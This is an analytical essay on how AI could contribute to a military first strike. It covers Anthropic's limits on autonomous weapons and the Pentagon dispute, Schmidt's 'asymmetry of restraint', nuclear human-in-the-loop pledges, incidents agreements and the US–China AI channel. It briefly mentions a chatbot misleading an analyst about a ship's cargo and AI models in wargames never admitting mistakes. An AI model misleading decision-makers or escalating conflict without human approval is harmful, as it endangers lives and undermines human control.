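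For now the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its contracts. The Pentagon's suppliers don't have to remove Claude unless a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC on 20 November that the department was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He also complained that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, much broader restrictions than the two Amodei described. The full contracts aren't public, so outsiders can't tell which account better matches them.

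### Amodei's reasons

Amodei called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital to defending democracy, and thought that fully autonomous ones might also prove critical to national defence. He objected to using the latter today because "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He also doubted that they would show the judgement of professional soldiers without proper oversight. Better technology could therefore remove much of his objection. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the weapons more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

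In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he gave another reason, which would still apply if the weapons worked perfectly. An army needs thousands of people to obey, and some of them may refuse a terrible order. A drone army might need only a handful of people, who could use it against other countries or their fellow citizens. But he also thought such weapons had legitimate uses in defending democracies, including Ukraine and perhaps Taiwan.

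Amodei's February statement doesn't mention first strikes, but both of his reasons are relevant to them. An unreliable weapon might fire by mistake during a standoff and make the other side think a war has begun. Removing people also leaves fewer who could refuse to carry out an unjustified attack. If ten people must carry out the order and each has a 5 per cent chance of stopping it, the chance that at least one will is 40 per cent. With fifty people it is 92 per cent, and with two it is about 10 per cent.

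This calculation assumes that people decide independently. Soldiers are trained to obey, and if all of them have seen the same false report of an enemy attack, perhaps none will refuse. A large crew therefore protects better against a reckless leader than against bad intelligence.

The two limits also leave the military free to use Claude in ways that could affect a first strike. Amodei supported uses that included intelligence analysis and operational planning. An analyst could therefore ask Claude to interpret a ship's cargo list without breaking either limit. The American military could also use it to look for submarines in sonar data, even though Amodei has worried publicly that powerful AI might expose submarines.

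### Testing the asymmetry of restraint

Schmidt doubts that limits like Anthropic's will last, because of the "asymmetry of restraint", the disadvantage of waiting for human approval when the enemy doesn't. In his interview with Gardels, he said history suggests that democracies can't accept that disadvantage for long.

The time and staff needed for human approval depend on what a person has to approve. If 1,000 drones attack over ten minutes, the defender faces 100 targets a minute. A person who takes 15 seconds to approve a shot can approve four a minute, so the defender needs 25 people. Employing them would be expensive, but requiring their approval would not necessarily lose the battle. One person could instead approve an attack on any warship in a certain area for the next hour. That would be much quicker, but the software would then decide what counts as a warship.

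Jamming strengthens Schmidt's argument, because nobody can approve a shot if the radio link is down. Armies can sometimes avoid the problem by steering drones through long fibre-optic cables, which the enemy can't jam, as both sides do with some drones in Ukraine. But a cable limits a drone's range, and it wouldn't help with a swarm searching for ships far out at sea.

Whether restraint can last also depends on how much a country gains by abandoning it. In the table, a higher number is a better result for the country in the left-hand column.

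| | Rival requires approval | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| Country requires approval | 3 | 0 |
| Country does not, and automatic fire gives a large advantage | 4 | 1 |
| Country does not, and automatic fire causes costly mistakes | 2 | 1 |

Schmidt has in mind the case where firing without approval gives a large advantage. A country then does better without approval whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival requires approval, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival does not. Both countries therefore end up with 1, although both would prefer 3. If automatic fire also causes serious mistakes, such as shooting down friendly aircraft or starting an unwanted battle, a country does better to require approval as long as it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Both could then keep requiring approval, but only if each trusts the other to do so, and neither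 can see the settings in the other's software.

Schmidt's historical example is poison gas. Germany released chlorine at Ypres in April 1915 and Britain used gas at Loos that September, so his account of the First World War is right. In the Second World War, Germany, Britain and the United States all had large stocks of gas but didn't use it on each other's armies, partly because they feared retaliation. Italy and Japan used gas before and during that war against Ethiopia and China, which could not retaliate with gas.

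The landmine treaty is better evidence for his view. More than 160 countries joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but Russia never did. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it, mainly because they feared a Russian invasion. All five are democracies, and they gave up a restraint that their likely enemy had not accepted.

These cases suggest that limits on individual shots will be hard to keep in a long war against an enemy that has no such limits. A limit on the first shot should be easier to keep. Its only disadvantage is what a country loses while someone decides whether to open fire, and afterwards the country's weapons could act more freely. A three-minute delay might be disastrous for a fleet packed into one harbour but do very little harm to a force scattered across the countryside. The first shot also matters most for crisis stability,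 because it can turn a crisis into a war.

### Why Schmidt exempts nuclear weapons

Schmidt thinks people must stay in the loop for nuclear weapons. He told Gardels that a mistake could end civilisation and that speed is less useful with these weapons than anywhere else. He worries less about a malfunction than about a machine that works exactly as designed "with bad data, and faster than anyone can stop it". He gave Petrov's response to the alarm as an example of a judgement that software built for speed might not make.

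Restraint in automating nuclear command need not put a country at a disadvantage if it has second-strike capability. A country whose submarines will survive a first strike can take an hour longer than its enemy to decide and still retaliate. It would gain little by automating the decision and would risk launching by mistake, so its situation resembles the last row of the table.

But Schmidt also predicts that AI will find hidden submarines and mobile launchers. If he is right, a government might have to launch within minutes or lose its weapons, and speed would become much more valuable. His case for keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons therefore depends on those weapons being safe from attack, and he expects AI to end that safety. The enormous harm a mistake could cause would still be a reason to keep people in charge, but frightened governments might accept that risk, as they have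 accepted the risks of launch on warning.

Horowitz's exception for states that doubt they could retaliate supports the same conclusion. A law North Korea adopted in 2022 provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system. This may mean that officers have orders to fire, not that a computer would launch the strike. Either way, the law is meant to convince an enemy that killing Kim Jong Un would not prevent retaliation, and a promise to wait for his decision would weaken that threat.

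### What nuclear states have promised

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's July 2026 factsheet *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the positions of seven states.

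| State | Position |
|---|---|
| United States | Repeated in May 2026 that a human will stay in the loop "in all cases" |
| Russia | Told other governments in 2026 that human judgement plays a decisive role, with strict oversight by its top leaders |
| China | Joined the 2024 statement with Biden; said in 2025 that relevant weapons must be under human control |
| Britain | Promised in 2022 to keep human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times |
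| France | Made a joint commitment with Britain and the United States in 2022 and noted it again before a 2026 conference |
| India | Said in February 2026 that nuclear decisions will remain under human control |
| Pakistan | Supports human control and urges every nuclear state to endorse it |

Israel and North Korea have no entries. The seven positions also differ in what they cover. The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the American, British and French commitment also covers actions critical to informing that decision. Those actions could in principle include judging whether a radar signal is a missile. Congress wrote a narrower version into a defence law for 2025, under which AI should not compromise the need for "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decision.

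The Arms Control Association says that governments haven't agreed on definitions or rules for AI in nuclear operations, and that the major nuclear powers aren't discussing how to enforce the principle. Russia objects to putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because they have no clear legal meaning. SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, compared China, India and the United States largely through technical journals and media and industry reports, because their official policies were so unclear.

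A country can keep its pledge to have a human in the loop on nuclear launch and still run many of the risks that worry strategists. A president with six minutes to decide under launch on warning meets that standard, and so does a submarine captain with authority to fire if the capital is destroyed. The pledges don't forbid either policy, and a foreign government could not easily check whether a computer had replaced the person.

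The person's judgement also depends on what the computer reports. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI in these systems could give leaders false confidence in their information. A president could satisfy the pledges with or without evidence independent of the machine. One who has such evidence and rejects nine false alarms in ten makes a mistaken launch 90% less likely than an automatic system would. One who sees only the machine's conclusion and rejects one in ten makes it only 10% less likely.

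The commitments still have some value, because an official who wanted to automate a launch system would have to argue against his government's public position. Christopher Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, describes the agreement between Biden and Xi as a response to the fear that leaders would let machines decide whether to start a nuclear war. The agreement addresses that fear reasonably well if both governments keep their word, but it doesn't cover the information AI might supply to leaders before they decide.

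### The Political Declaration and an incidents agreement

The American government addressed a wider range of problems in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, launched in 2023. Dozens of countries have endorsed it, though not China or Russia. The endorsing countries undertake to train people to understand the limits of military AI, to reduce the risk of automation bias, and to maintain the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version also included a commitment to human control of nuclear weapons, but the final one left it out.

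The declaration isn't legally binding. The Trump administration has not rescinded it, according to the Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb*. Its provisions on training and testing deal more directly with false reports than the nuclear pledges do. If American forces had applied those provisions strictly to chatbots, the analyst who misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo might have checked the manifest first. But a general commitment to train people doesn't specify how an analyst should verify a chatbot's answer, or who should stop an unchecked report.

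Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an international autonomous incidents agreement in a 2021 report, *AI and International Stability*. They modelled it on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. Soviet and American ships had been harassing each other and sometimes colliding. The two navies agreed to keep clear of each other's formations, to signal their manoeuvres, and not to simulate attacks. Their officers also met every year to discuss incidents.

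A similar agreement for autonomous craft could set distances between rival drones and rules for how a drone should behave when it meets another country's ship. Governments could mark their autonomous vehicles so that other crews know no person is steering, and agree on how to explain an accident. These measures would reduce the danger Altmann and Sauer described, in which two swarms react to each other and start a battle. They would also give a government a way to admit a mistake, which none of the models did in Payne's games.

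A government would then have to decide whether to believe the explanation. If it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a drone attack was deliberate, and its rival would call any attack an accident, the excuse should not change that estimate. If the rival would call a deliberate attack an accident only half the time, the excuse lowers the chance to about 11 per cent. Sharing the drone's records might lower it further, but navies would hesitate to show an enemy how their software works.

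The 1972 agreement worked partly because both navies could see whether a ship kept its distance. An autonomous incidents agreement could work the same way if it limits machines' visible behavior, such as how closely they approach. A rule about how much freedom the software has would be much harder to enforce.

### The US–China channel

On 25 September 2026 the White House announced that the United States and China would create a communication channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that China confirmed both in almost the same words, except that the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November.

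On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States and China had agreed to establish a dialogue and would use it to compare methods of testing advanced models and of keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that people should be involved in any military decision made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" (quoted in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). The Chinese state news agency, Xinhua, gave a vaguer account, in which Xi said the countries should work together to keep AI under human control (quoted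 in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). This doesn't necessarily mean that he accepted a rule for military operations.

*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by late November neither government had explained how the understanding would work. The word "major" needs the most explanation. It would presumably cover a missile attack on a fleet, but perhaps not one drone shooting down another. In RAND's wargame, the fighting grew from small actions of that kind. A rule that applies only to major actions might not require a human decision until machines had already made the crisis much worse.

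Both governments also want more military AI. On 30 September, five days after the White House announced the channel, Hegseth said he would set up an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, has introduced two bills meant to protect human accountability and judgement in the armed forces, but Congress has not passed them. Bessent sees no contradiction between the agreement with Xi and the race to build better AI. He is right that a country can build better AI and still require a person to approve major attacks, but better AI could make the other country's forces more vulnerable, whoever approves the attack.

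A working communication channel could help after an accident. If an American drone fired on a Chinese ship, American officials could say within minutes that they had not ordered the attack and were recalling the other drones. But this requires the other side to answer, and China refused the American defence secretary's request to speak to his counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Even a prompt conversation might be too slow to stop two swarms that respond to each other in seconds, though it could stop the leaders from continuing the battle.

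### What the limits cover

The limits deal with different ways in which AI could contribute to a first strike.

| Limit | A machine attacks without approval | Leaders believe a false report | Hidden forces become easier to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's contract terms | Prevents it for Claude only | No effect | No effect |
| Human control of nuclear launch | Prevents it for nuclear weapons | Helps if the person has other evidence | No effect |
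| Political Declaration | Encourages testing and off switches | Encourages training against automation bias | No effect |
| Autonomous incidents agreement | Makes accidental clashes less likely | Helps governments explain accidents | No effect |
| US–China channel | No direct effect | Lets one side correct the other's mistake | No effect |

Keeping a human in charge of nuclear launch does not make submarines harder to find. If AI helped the United States track every Chinese missile submarine, a Chinese leader would still decide whether to launch, but with a much greater fear of losing the weapons. The American president would also be in full control, and might be more tempted to attack. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, by SIPRI researchers (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), treats threats to second-strike forces as a separate risk from AI in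 nuclear command, which is sensible because the two need different remedies.

During the Cold War, some arms-control specialists suggested setting aside areas of ocean where navies would not hunt each other's missile submarines. This would address the danger more directly than any promise about launch decisions. A country could notice some violations, such as enemy ships or drones entering the area. It would be much less likely to know if its rival was using AI to find submarines in data from satellites or distant sensors, so it would still need submarines that are hard to find.
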